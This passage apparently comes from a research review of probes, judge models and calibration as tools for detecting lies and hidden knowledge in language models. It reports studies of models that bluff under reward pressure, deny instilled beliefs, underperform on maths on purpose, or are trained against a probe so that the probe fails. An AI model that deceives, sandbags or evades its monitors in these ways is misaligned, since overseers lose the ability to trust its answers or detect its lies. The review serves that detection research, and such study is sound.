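EleutherAI's best method without access to activations used a separate 9-billion-parameter model as a judge. The judge first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect model's reply. It then rewrote the reply as a list of factual claims and classified the reply as honest or deceptive. The method's average AUROC was 0.926. Adding the suspect model's assessment of its own reply and, in a few cases, a linear probe raised this to 0.945. The organisers' best baseline activation probe scored 0.644.

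After the competition, the team ran five of its linear probes on a wider collection of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets but significantly worse than chance on at least one, where it gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies. A probe that had lost its signal would score about 0.5, so the lower scores suggest that the probes detect something real whose relation to lying changes between settings.

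The judge's own knowledge of the answers can explain its success without any skill at detecting lies. The team collected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired each with the same reply, that it didn't know the answer. The identical replies contained no clue, but three judges still distinguished false denials from true ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Predicting from only whether a judge could answer the question correctly gave an AUROC of about 0.82. Models learn from much of the same text, so what one knows is a good guide to what another knows. A judge that relies on its own knowledge can't help with facts that only the suspect model knows, which are the facts people most want a probe for.

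### Uses that survive the objections

Probes remain useful for comparing candidate answers to questions of a familiar kind. If a probe ranks the right answer first on held-out questions more often than both the output probabilities and a text-only classifier do, the model's activations contain information about the answer that its outputs don't fully express. The gap between stated and probed answers is then meaningful for those questions, though it doesn't measure everything the model knows. Calling the information a belief would also require evidence that it is coherent and that the model uses it.

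An auditor can also use a probe to tell hidden knowledge from missing knowledge. In one of Dingeto's tests, the probe identified the right option 85% of the time when a model concealed its answers. After unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge, the probe's accuracy on hazardous subjects fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% it reached on questions the model had never been able to answer.

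A third use is to flag answers for closer inspection. Mallen and colleagues combined probe scores from every layer and measured how unusual the pattern was compared with the patterns on Alice's easy questions. This distinguished Bob's contexts from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95, without using any examples of untruthful answers. Such a flag doesn't have to identify the true answer, and a false alarm only adds the time needed to check it.

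All three results depend on the assumption that nobody has trained the model against the probe. Dingeto deliberately trained a model this way, and the probe's accuracy fell to its level on questions the model didn't know the answer to, even though the model could still answer correctly when given its trigger phrase.

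## Whether internal signals survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's activations, so it can affect a probe even when nobody trains the model against that probe. This makes it harder to test the prediction that honesty training improves stated answers but leaves probe accuracy unchanged. Most of the evidence comes from other kinds of fine-tuning, including some that make models less honest, but it still helps show which internal signals last and why a probe can fail when the information is still there.

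### Frozen and refit probes

A frozen probe keeps its old w and b, while a refit probe gets new ones. How their results differ depends on how fine-tuning has moved the activations:

| Change in the activations | Frozen probe with its old cut-off | AUROC of the frozen probe | Refit probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases move equally far along w | Misjudges many cases | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The difference between true and false turns to a new direction | Less accurate | Lower | Unchanged |
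| The difference shrinks or disappears | Less accurate | Lower | Less accurate |

Suppose true and false statements differ by 10 units along the probe's direction w, and fine-tuning rotates that difference by 60°. The frozen probe measures only 10 × cos 60° = 5 units, while a refit probe can follow the new direction and measure all 10. A company that wants to keep using an old monitor after an update needs to know how well the frozen probe works. A refit probe shows whether someone with new labels could still recover the information.

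Real training often combines these changes. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on code. A frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refit at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792, so refitting avoided about half of the loss. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that probes matched to a model still in training fell almost to chance within 1,500 further steps. Undoing a rotation reversed about half of that drift, and the rest required a more complicated correction.

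How much the truth direction rotates also depends on the type of fine-tuning. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that it rotated in models with emergent misalignment, where training on narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. Fine-tuning a model to adopt a persona caused no comparable rotation. But *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a frozen probe can still work after a rotation in models trained to imitate a stronger model's outputs.

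Refitting also has a problem, which *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates with a simple game. A model sees a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite value. A probe fitted only on conversations with allies could be detecting either the truth or the required answer, because the two always match there, as they do in Alice's contexts in the quirky models. With rivals, the two are always opposites, so a probe that detects the required answer with an AUROC of 0.98 will have an AUROC of 0.02 for the truth.

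Jayabahu gave one Llama model 14 versions of the instructions without changing its weights. In conversations with rivals, a single frozen probe had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 across the versions, while probes refit for each version ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. The low scores therefore probably came from refitting the probes, not from instructions reversing the model's representation of the truth. For one version, the refit probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same conversations, although both had scored 1.000 on new conversations with allies.

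A frozen probe can do worse than a refit one. When a Gemma model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe trained on the original game and then frozen scored as low as 0.282, while refit probes reached 1.000. Researchers need to measure both frozen and refit probes, and they should fit the probe on cases where the truth and the expected answer differ. That is difficult for an auditor who hasn't yet caught the model lying.

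### When a model stops admitting ignorance

Developers often fine-tune an assistant to answer questions in a particular field, and it may then invent answers where it used to admit ignorance. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) produced this effect by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. They then fitted probes to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions.

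Probes fitted on the fine-tuned model did well at every layer. So did probes fitted before the fine-tuning and applied unchanged, which means the relevant direction had moved little. The researchers conclude that the model still recognised the limits of its knowledge but had lost the ability to express this. The test questions came from FalseQA, where the unanswerable questions rest on a false premise. A probe might partly detect that such questions sound odd, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary gaps in knowledge.

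Further training on examples of saying "I don't know" restored much of the lost honesty after only 60 updates. Shi and colleagues take this speed as another sign that the model had kept its self-knowledge. They therefore designed a repair that changes only some of the weights. First, they estimate how important each neuron is for honesty and for the new task, using the average squared gradient of each loss. They then rank the neurons by

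priority = honesty importance × log(honesty importance / task importance)

A neuron with an importance of 8 for honesty and 2 for the task gets a priority of about 11, while one with an importance of 8 for both gets 0. The method selects the half of the neurons with the highest priority in each of the 40% of layers that fine-tuning changed most. It returns these neurons, about 20% of the parameters, to their values before fine-tuning, then adjusts them to work with the neurons that keep their fine-tuned values. The repair uses 128 honesty examples and 128 task examples and takes about four minutes.

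The table gives averages over five honesty tests. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses with the share of its refusals that are correct. The refusal difference is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones.

| Model | F1 | Refusal difference | Accuracy on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on HotpotQA | 52.0 | 31.1 points | 30.7% |
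| Retrained on 5,000 "I don't know" examples | 70.6 | 33.4 points | 27.1% |
| Repaired | 72.8 | 42.6 points | 30.3% |

F1 can be misleading here because a model that refuses every question gets an F1 of 67 on a test where half of the questions are unanswerable, even though its refusal difference is 0. Retraining raised F1 by almost 19 points but the refusal difference by only about 2, so it mainly made the model refuse more often. The repair raised the refusal difference by nearly 12 points, which means the model's refusals matched the unanswerable questions better.

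Choosing the right neurons accounts for only part of this improvement. When Shi and colleagues restored the same number of randomly chosen neurons and made the same kind of adjustment, the refusal difference still rose to 36.3 points. By their measure, the full method recovers about a third of the honesty that fine-tuning removed.

### Ranking and cut-off in models that bluff

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov trained models on puzzles in Datalog, a logic language, with a reward that could favour bluffing. Each puzzle gives facts and rules and asks whether a goal follows from them. The model can answer DERIVABLE and give a proof, or UNDERIVABLE and list everything that does follow. A program checks the proof or the list.

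The model gets a reward of 1 for a valid proof, r for a valid list, and b for answering DERIVABLE without a valid proof. If the goal doesn't follow, answering DERIVABLE is a bluff that always gets b, while an honest answer gets r only if the list is valid. The starting model's lists were valid 77% of the time, so with b = 0.6, honesty has the higher average reward only if r is above 0.6/0.77, or about 0.78. When bluffing had the higher average reward, many of the models stopped giving honest answers almost entirely.

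A probe fitted before this training distinguished derivable from underivable puzzles with 99% accuracy. Applied unchanged to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing, it still ranked the puzzles with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. At its original cut-off, however, it classified 55–98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable, much as the models did. Refitted probes were 97.5–98.8% accurate.

Both results can be true because the average scores of underivable puzzles shifted. In honest models, these averages were between −18 and −9, below the original cut-off of 0, so the probe classified most of the puzzles correctly. In the collapsed models, the averages rose to between +2 and +13, above the cut-off but still below the derivable puzzles' averages of +22 to +27. The table compares two collapsed models with two that ended honest.

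| Outcome of training | Honest answers on underivable puzzles | Frozen probe, old cut-off | AUROC of the frozen probe | Refit probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | 0% | 50.8% correct | 0.916 | 97.5% correct |
| Collapsed | 1% | 72.5% correct | 0.987 | 97.9% correct |
| Fell, then recovered | 85% | 95.0% correct | 0.999 | 98.3% correct |
| Remained honest | 100% | 99.2% correct | 1.000 | 99.6% correct |

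An auditor who relied on the old cut-off would have missed most of the bluffs, even though the probe still ranked the puzzles well. A new cut-off would have caught many more. If the auditor knew that half of the puzzles were derivable, the median score would be a reasonable choice, as with the small model that answered YES to everything. Otherwise, the auditor would need some labelled puzzles from the fine-tuned model to set the cut-off.

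The scores may have moved because the original probe detected both the truth and the answer the model was about to give. The starting model was nearly always honest, so the two usually matched when the researchers fitted the probe. The probe also read the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. Training then changed the answer but left the truth signal largely in place.

Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning changes the last position more than the text before it. Laubrock tested whether probes could still tell human from AI writing when moved between base models and their post-trained versions. On the text itself, the probes lost at most 0.15 in d′ on average, compared with 0.7 to 1.9 at the last position in the upper third of the network. The contrast is large, although many of the probes on the text were at their maximum score, which could hide small changes.

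The Datalog result comes from a 3-billion-parameter model and one kind of puzzle. But each underivable puzzle is a copy of a derivable one with a single element changed, which rules out some simple shortcuts. On harder puzzles, where the starting probe was only 90% accurate, its AUROC ranged from 0.895 to 0.953 across six collapsed models.

### Detecting a fact and detecting a lie

The lie detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested did much worse. To make sure their 13 model organisms believed what they denied, the researchers removed training examples whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. They then tested some of the organisms on new tasks where the belief mattered only indirectly. For example, some organisms believe that the user is female but deny knowing the user's gender. If such a model translates the user's sentence "I was very pleased" into French, it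 should choose the feminine form.

The model organisms with a belief about gender acted on it in 60% of these tests for one underlying model and 78% for the other. They didn't need to act on it every time, since a model could often give an acceptable answer without using the belief. Organisms that deliberately did badly at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths problems.

The table compares three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning, with median results for lies that a prompt requested and for lies that fine-tuning had instilled. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 0.5.

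| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained | AUROC, prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Probe on the model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Classifier using answer probabilities for unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

A judge model that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected model organisms with revealing reasoning.

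Part of the decline again comes from the cut-off. The first probe's balanced accuracy was close to guessing, but its AUROC was 0.75, so it still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often. The AUROCs fell as well, so a better cut-off would reverse only part of the decline. Outdated probe directions can't fully explain it either, because the researchers trained new detectors for every organism. But they trained these detectors on prompted lies, so each one still had to generalise to a different kind of lie.

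They also used prompts to produce the gender behaviour, to separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the new kind of lie. The "Did you lie?" probe did well on these prompted versions, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of at least 0.90, so fine-tuning probably caused its decline on the trained organisms. The other two detectors were near chance in balanced accuracy even on the prompted versions, so this kind of lie was enough to make them fail without fine-tuning.

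These results are compatible with those of Shi and colleagues and Bottman and Oblomkov, whose probes detected whether a question had an answer or whether a goal followed, while Cooney and colleagues tried to detect whether the model was lying. A model may need to keep a fact to do its other tasks. The gender organisms need the user's supposed gender for translation, and the bluffing models can still get the full reward by proving derivable goals. Neither kind of model needs an internal signal that marks a statement as a lie, and a denial learned through fine-tuning might become automatic.

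This explanation needs a direct test, such as fitting a probe for the user's supposed gender in the same organisms. If the probe succeeded, an auditor could detect the lie by comparing the probe's result with the model's denial. But the auditor would need to know which fact to look for. A general lie detector would be more useful because it wouldn't require that knowledge.

### Why training on wrong answers can make probes look better

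Probes improved in Zolfaghari's study of models trained on wrong answers, *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, and traces of fine-tuning may explain why. A probe could distinguish each model's activations from those of a counterpart trained on correct answers with an AUROC of at least 0.9997.

To measure the general traces that fine-tuning leaves, Zolfaghari trained two more copies of each model on random sets of examples unrelated to honesty. A probe could tell these copies apart with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00, even from the first layer, so any two separately fine-tuned copies may be easy to distinguish. The honesty direction overlapped little with the direction that separated the control copies, so it may reflect more than these traces. But because the honesty probes were already near perfect, this control had limited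 power to show how much the traces had helped them.

The probes also failed when Zolfaghari rephrased the questions, with AUROC falling to between 0.52 and 0.59, which suggests that they depended heavily on the original wording. The probes only identify which copy of the model produced the activations, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model trained on wrong answers still represents the right ones. It gives no reason to think that dishonest training makes latent knowledge easier to read.

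### Training that improves the answers

Very few studies measure both internal signals and stated answers before and after honesty training. Shi and colleagues compared probes for the fine-tuning that damaged honesty, but their results on repairing it concern stated answers. The best paired measurements come from Laubrock, who studied general assistant training. He asked models whether negated statements about geography were true. The table gives d′, and a perfect score on this test is 4.54.

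| Model | Probe, before → after | Answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 → 4.54 | 0.80 → 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 → 4.54 | −0.88 → 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 → 4.54 | 4.54 → 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 → 4.31 | 4.54 → 3.80 |

OLMo 2's answers closed about 61% of their gap with the probe (2.30 of 3.74 points), and Apertus's answers closed all of it. Both base models had answered "False" almost every time, and simple truth probes on them had been largely insensitive to the word "not". Training seems to have corrected how these models used negation, which isn't the same as making them less willing to deceive. On ordinary factual statements, OLMo 2's answers were already close to the probe (1.79 and 2.15), and training barely changed either.

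Laubrock also added to the training data 2,000 correctly labelled judgments about whether a human or an AI had written a news text. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, while probes on the text changed little. But its answers on chat messages became systematically wrong. They agreed with a probe he had fitted on the base model's activations for news texts, and that probe also reversed the labels on chats. Training had brought the answers closer to something the model represented, but that representation reliably indicated authorship only for some kinds of text.

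Bottman and Oblomkov trained one model for two rounds with a reward given only for valid proofs and lists. Its rate of honest answers on underivable puzzles rose only from 94.2% to 96.5%, because it had little dishonesty to correct. A refit probe's accuracy stayed at about 90%, while the share of valid lists rose from 66% to 77%. The model became better at supporting its answers, with no sign that it represented the truth more clearly.

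*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) studies something closer to honesty training itself. It uses probe scores as the training signal to make models more honest, then tests the models' behaviour and whether dishonesty remains detectable. It compares frozen probes with probes updated during training. As the title indicates, it concludes that such training can preserve the ability to monitor a model. However, detecting dishonest behaviour is different from recovering a fact that the model leaves unstated.

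Training a model specifically to make deception easier to detect can make detection worse in other settings. *Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique*, a small experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned the model to improve a deception probe's score on role-played lies. The probe got better on new examples of the same kind but worse on deception from other prompts. Limiting how much the fine-tuning could change the model reduced this problem, but the probe never generalised as well as it had before the fine-tuning.

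## What base models reveal that instruction-tuned models do not

Researchers who asked Gemma the Volvo question suspected that assistant training causes part of the gap between what a model represents and what it says. If they are right, a base model should give answers, or at least express doubts, that its instruction-tuned version leaves out, and honesty training would mainly reverse that effect. If the base model already has the same gap, honesty training has to teach the model a behavior it never had.

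### How to question a base model

A base model only continues text, so it may follow a bare question with more questions, as if it were writing an exam paper. Researchers therefore write the beginning of a document in which the answer should come next. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022), an early Anthropic study, listed lettered options, ended the prompt with "Answer:" and measured the probability the model gave each letter. For open questions, researchers usually use few-shot prompting, which means putting a few solved examples first to show the model what form the answer should take.

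An instruction-tuned model normally gets its question inside a chat template, which marks the user's turn and the assistant's. Comparing it with a base model can therefore change the weights, the template and the examples at once. Kadavath and colleagues found that even a base model was less accurate when they replaced one option with "none of the above", although the model's knowledge was the same.

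Tuned models can also do badly on prompts written for base models. When Villuri and colleagues gave the tuned 0.6B model their base-model prompt, the AUROC of its logit margin was 0.60, compared with 0.89 in its usual chat format. Someone who used only the base-model prompt might have concluded that tuning had destroyed most of the model's ability to judge arguments. The tuned 4B model scored 0.98 with both prompts.

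A better comparison has three conditions: the base model, the tuned model with the same prompt, and the tuned model with its chat template. The first two differ only in their weights, and the last two only in the prompt.

### Calibration before and after tuning

A model is calibrated if it is right as often as its probabilities imply. To measure this, researchers group answers by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

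error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a base model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, and another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. Its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. After tuning, it answers all 200 with 95% confidence and gets 136 right. Accuracy rises from 65% to 68%, but calibration error rises to 0.27, and the user can no longer tell from the model's confidence which answers are doubtful.

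Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that large base models were well calibrated on suitably formatted multiple-choice questions. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) described the base version of GPT-4 as highly calibrated and showed that post-training made it much less so. Neither result separated the effect of the weights from that of the chat format.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) did separate them, by testing all three conditions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The table gives the calibration errors.

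| Model | Base | Tuned, same prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On average, the change in weights added 0.131 to the calibration error and raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points. The template added another 0.027 to the error and 1.1 points to accuracy. In each family, tuning harmed the calibration of the larger model less. The damage can be greater on harder questions. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that on MMLU-Pro the error of Gemma 3 27B rose from 0.04 to 0.48, while its accuracy fell only from 49.4% to 47.8%.

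Part of the template's effect seems to come from whether the answer is presented as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed tuned models identical answers in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked how likely each was to be correct. On average, the models gave "True" a probability 16 points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn. An auditor who asks a model to check its own statements may therefore get a more honest answer by presenting them as someone else's.

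### Why tuning makes models overconfident

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why base models tend to be calibrated. Suppose on some kind of question a model puts 70% of its probability on its top answer but is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss, treating all other answers as one, is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Pre-training should produce an improvement this simple, as long as the model can predict which answer it is about to give.

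They tested this by sampling 50 answers to each question, grouping them by meaning, and comparing how often the most common answer appeared with how often it was right. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. The models became underconfident on maths problems when they reasoned first. The theory allows for this, because a model can't easily predict the result of a calculation it hasn't done.

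Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Alignment Paradox* that the DPO loss keeps falling as the preferred answer's advantage grows, however large that advantage already is. Training therefore always pushes the model to become more certain, even about a fact it has no basis for judging. Learned rewards can add to this pressure. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain answers an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86.

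It is less clear whether supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, also causes overconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a supervised version of Mistral 7B was better calibrated than one that also had DPO. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) likewise found that Qwen3 4B was well calibrated after supervised training and worse calibrated after DPO or reinforcement learning on the same data. But *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that supervised tuning alone made models overconfident on the MMLU exam. The results may differ because *Know When You're Wrong* trained and tested on some of the same tasks, while the label-smoothing study tuned models on general instructions and tested them on MMLU.

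Some of this overconfidence is only a matter of how the logits are scaled. Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected it in their models by adjusting the temperature, a number the software divides every logit by before calculating probabilities. If two answers differ by 4 logits, the higher-ranked one gets a probability of 0.98 at a temperature of 1 and 0.88 at a temperature of 2. The ranking stays the same, so a model can become miscalibrated without getting more answers wrong, and adjusting the temperature would reveal its uncertainty without changing its top answer.

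### Confident mistakes

Huang and colleagues asked five pairs of base and tuned models 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers given with near certainty, defined as an average token probability of at least 0.95. Each base model gave between 38 and 104 such answers, while each tuned model gave between 560 and 2,061.

The tuned models also gave more correct answers with high confidence, so these counts alone exaggerate the change. For Mistral 7B, 4% of the base model's confident answers were wrong, compared with 25% of the tuned model's. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 3% to 11%. High confidence is still a much weaker reason to trust an answer after tuning.

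Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the weights, but their counts suggest a larger role for the prompt. The base version of Llama 3 8B made 18 confident errors, while the tuned version made 108 with the same prompt and 637 with the chat template. The change in weights therefore accounts for only 15% of the extra errors. The same calculation gives 34% for Qwen3 8B and 51% for Mistral 7B. These figures are approximate because the paper's counts for the same model differ between experiments (50 and 92 for the base version of Qwen3 8B).

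The tuned model's confident errors seem to hide its uncertainty more than they hide facts. To check whether the correct answers were still there, the researchers converted the activations at each layer of Mistral 7B into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. When the tuned model was confidently wrong, the correct token ranked first in only 3.8% of cases and below 50th in more than 35%. Linear probes on the middle layers also found no sign that the model had kept the correct answer.

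A model's uncertainty does become harder to find in its outputs after instruction tuning. When several sampled answers to the same question differ in meaning, the model is usually uncertain. This variation separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models, but only 0.51 in tuned models. *BaseCal* (2026) tries to recover the lost information by using signals from the base model to recalibrate the tuned one. However, *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that for five Qwen3 models, how often the tuned model repeated an answer was a better guide to its correctness than the base version's confidence in it.

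### Facts and truth directions inside the two models

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for changes that post-training makes inside Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They ran a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", through a model and recorded its activations. They then ran a false one, "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced the activations at a single layer and position with those from the true statement. If the model's verdict moved towards TRUE, that location carried relevant information. They repeated this for every layer and position to map where the model stores or uses the fact.

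The maps for base and tuned Llama had correlations of 0.98 or more on all seven sets of statements. The researchers had set the lower half of the scale to zero and rounded the rest to ten levels, which may have made the maps look more alike. Copying activations between the models revealed more, because activations from the base model almost always worked in the tuned one, but the reverse often failed. Apparently the tuned model could still use the old representations of facts and had also developed new ones that the base model couldn't use.

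They also fitted truth probes like those Marks and Tegmark used, and always tested them on a type of statement the probes had not been trained on. The table shows how well probes and steering directions from each model worked on tuned Llama. A steering effect of 1 would move the model's verdict all the way to the opposite answer.

| Statements | Probe accuracy: tuned / base | Steering effect: tuned / base |
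|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% / 95.9% | 0.88 / 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 95.2% / 98.9% | 0.84 / 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% / 92.2% | 0.71 / 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.8% / 96.5% | 0.79 / 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% / 95.1% | 0.73 / 0.77 |
| General facts | 82.5% / 80.9% | 0.62 / 0.66 |

The base model's truth direction worked about as well as the tuned model's own, so assistant training probably didn't create the truth signal. But the experiment used simple statements that both models judge in a TRUE-or-FALSE format, and it doesn't show what happens to facts that a model fails to state.

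Assistant training left the model's representation of truth mostly unchanged but gave it a largely new mechanism for refusing to answer. Adding the tuned model's own refusal direction made it refuse all of the harmless requests in the test, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. This is roughly what the withholding view predicts, although refusing a harmful request is not the same as lying about a fact.

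### Does tuning only select a style?

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pre-training, and later training teaches it which format to use with users. They originally supported this by showing that training on about 1,000 examples could turn a base model into a good assistant.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) makes the claim measurable. The measure is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it can use the model's weights. This length includes any prompt, training data or extra weights in the program. If a short program is enough, most of the necessary information must already be in the model.

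On their own, the base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about as long as a short email, raised the accuracy of Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. The smaller Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score as a base model, but after post-training, programs longer than 10,000 bits made little difference. This suggests that post-training makes existing abilities much easier to use.

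Post-training also seems to add something. The researchers' best score with the base version of another model, SmolLM3, was 58.4%, compared with 82.8% after post-training. Since the post-training data included examples for this test, the difference can't be due to style alone. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. Adapting only a model's output layer reproduced much of the effect of alignment training, especially on safety and toxicity, but not all of it.

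### Fine-tuning on new facts

When tuning does teach new facts, it can make old ones harder to elicit. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first sorted questions by how well a base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, could already answer them. They gave the model each question with ten different sets of four solved examples, and for each set recorded its top answer and 16 random samples.

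The model's top answer was always right for 24% of the questions and sometimes right for another 23%. For 17%, the right answer appeared only among the random samples, and for 36% it never appeared. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on questions from one of these four groups at a time. The table compares stopping training at the best point with continuing until the model had memorised every example.

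| Facts in the training data | Accuracy on all test questions | Accuracy on questions the base model always got right |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% |
| Sometimes right | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2% → 35.4% | 95.0% → 73.5% |
| Never right | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |

After memorising unfamiliar facts, the model got 44% of its formerly reliable answers wrong. The experiment doesn't show whether the model had lost the knowledge behind those answers or merely stopped stating it. A probe refit on the fine-tuned model could help determine which. Unfamiliar facts did little harm when training stopped early, because the model learned them much more slowly than familiar ones.

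Across mixtures of known and unknown facts, a simple formula predicted test accuracy well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training data made up of known facts the model has already learned to answer, and u is the same share for unknown facts. If the training data is half known and half unknown facts, a model that has learned only the known half would score about 40.6%, and one that has learned both halves would score about 36.4%.

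Later research offers possible explanations. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), other teams found that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, and that models respond to unfamiliar questions the way they learned to respond to unfamiliar training examples. Honesty training could therefore backfire if its "honest" answers contain facts the model doesn't know, because the model would learn to assert things without any basis.

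### Gaps that assistant training did not create

Before any assistant training, there were 17% of questions for which PaLM 2-S sometimes produced the right answer but never ranked it first. After fine-tuning on a natural mix of questions, stopped early, the model correctly answered 14% of such questions in the test set, compared with 1.8% of those for which the base model had never produced the right answer.

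The small model that answered YES to every logic question was also biased toward YES as a base model. Villuri and colleagues found that the 0.6B base model's average logit margin was already 2.6 standard deviations above zero. If the margins followed a normal curve, the model would answer YES more than 99% of the time, and it did answer YES almost always. Its margin still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.91. The 4B base model's average margin was only 0.2 standard deviations below zero, and the model was 91.4% accurate. Preference training therefore didn't create the bias, although the experiment covers only two models from one family. The tuned 0.6B model had a larger average margin of 4.6 standard deviations, but this doesn't prove that training made the bias worse, because the two versions had different prompts.

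Assistant training can also close gaps between what a base model knows and what it answers. In Laubrock's tests, it brought two models' answers about negated statements much closer to what probes could already read. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, GPT-4's base version was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but it improved greatly after the same post-training that worsened its calibration.

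Assistant training most clearly adds overconfidence and new habits of refusal. Overconfidence hides a model's doubts, and honesty training might lead the model to express them again without producing more correct answers. Refusal is more likely to hide facts that a base model would state, particularly on subjects that developers trained the assistant to avoid. On those subjects, having the assistant complete text without a chat template can sometimes recover the answer.

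## Censored models as a natural test

Several Chinese developers train their open-weight models to avoid or distort politically sensitive subjects. When asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, these models often refuse or make false claims, but they occasionally answer correctly. They could hardly guess the right names and dates, so they must have learned at least some of the facts. These models are a more natural test of honesty training than the dishonest models in earlier studies because no researcher trained them to lie for an experiment. Casademunt and colleagues based their test on two of Alibaba's models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

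### Ninety questions and their reference facts

The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, including Tibet, Falun Gong and the Great Leap Forward. They sampled five answers to each question from Qwen3-32B, and another model graded each answer from 0 for misinformation to 100 for a correct answer, with 50 for a refusal. They kept the 100 questions with the lowest average grades, 10 for development and 90 for the test. Because a refusal got a higher grade than a falsehood, this selected questions that Qwen3-32B tends to answer falsely rather than decline.

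To get reference facts, they sampled 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 mini, which isn't censored on these subjects. They split the answers into individual claims, merged duplicates and had a third model check each claim. This left more than 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question. For the question of why the police detained the dissident Liu Xiaobo in 2008, one fact is that he had helped write Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic freedoms.

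A grading model then checks whether an answer mentions, omits or contradicts each fact. It also flags complete refusals and gives each answer an "honesty score" for accuracy and completeness. Despite its name, the score measures whether the answer matches the facts, not whether the tested model believes it.

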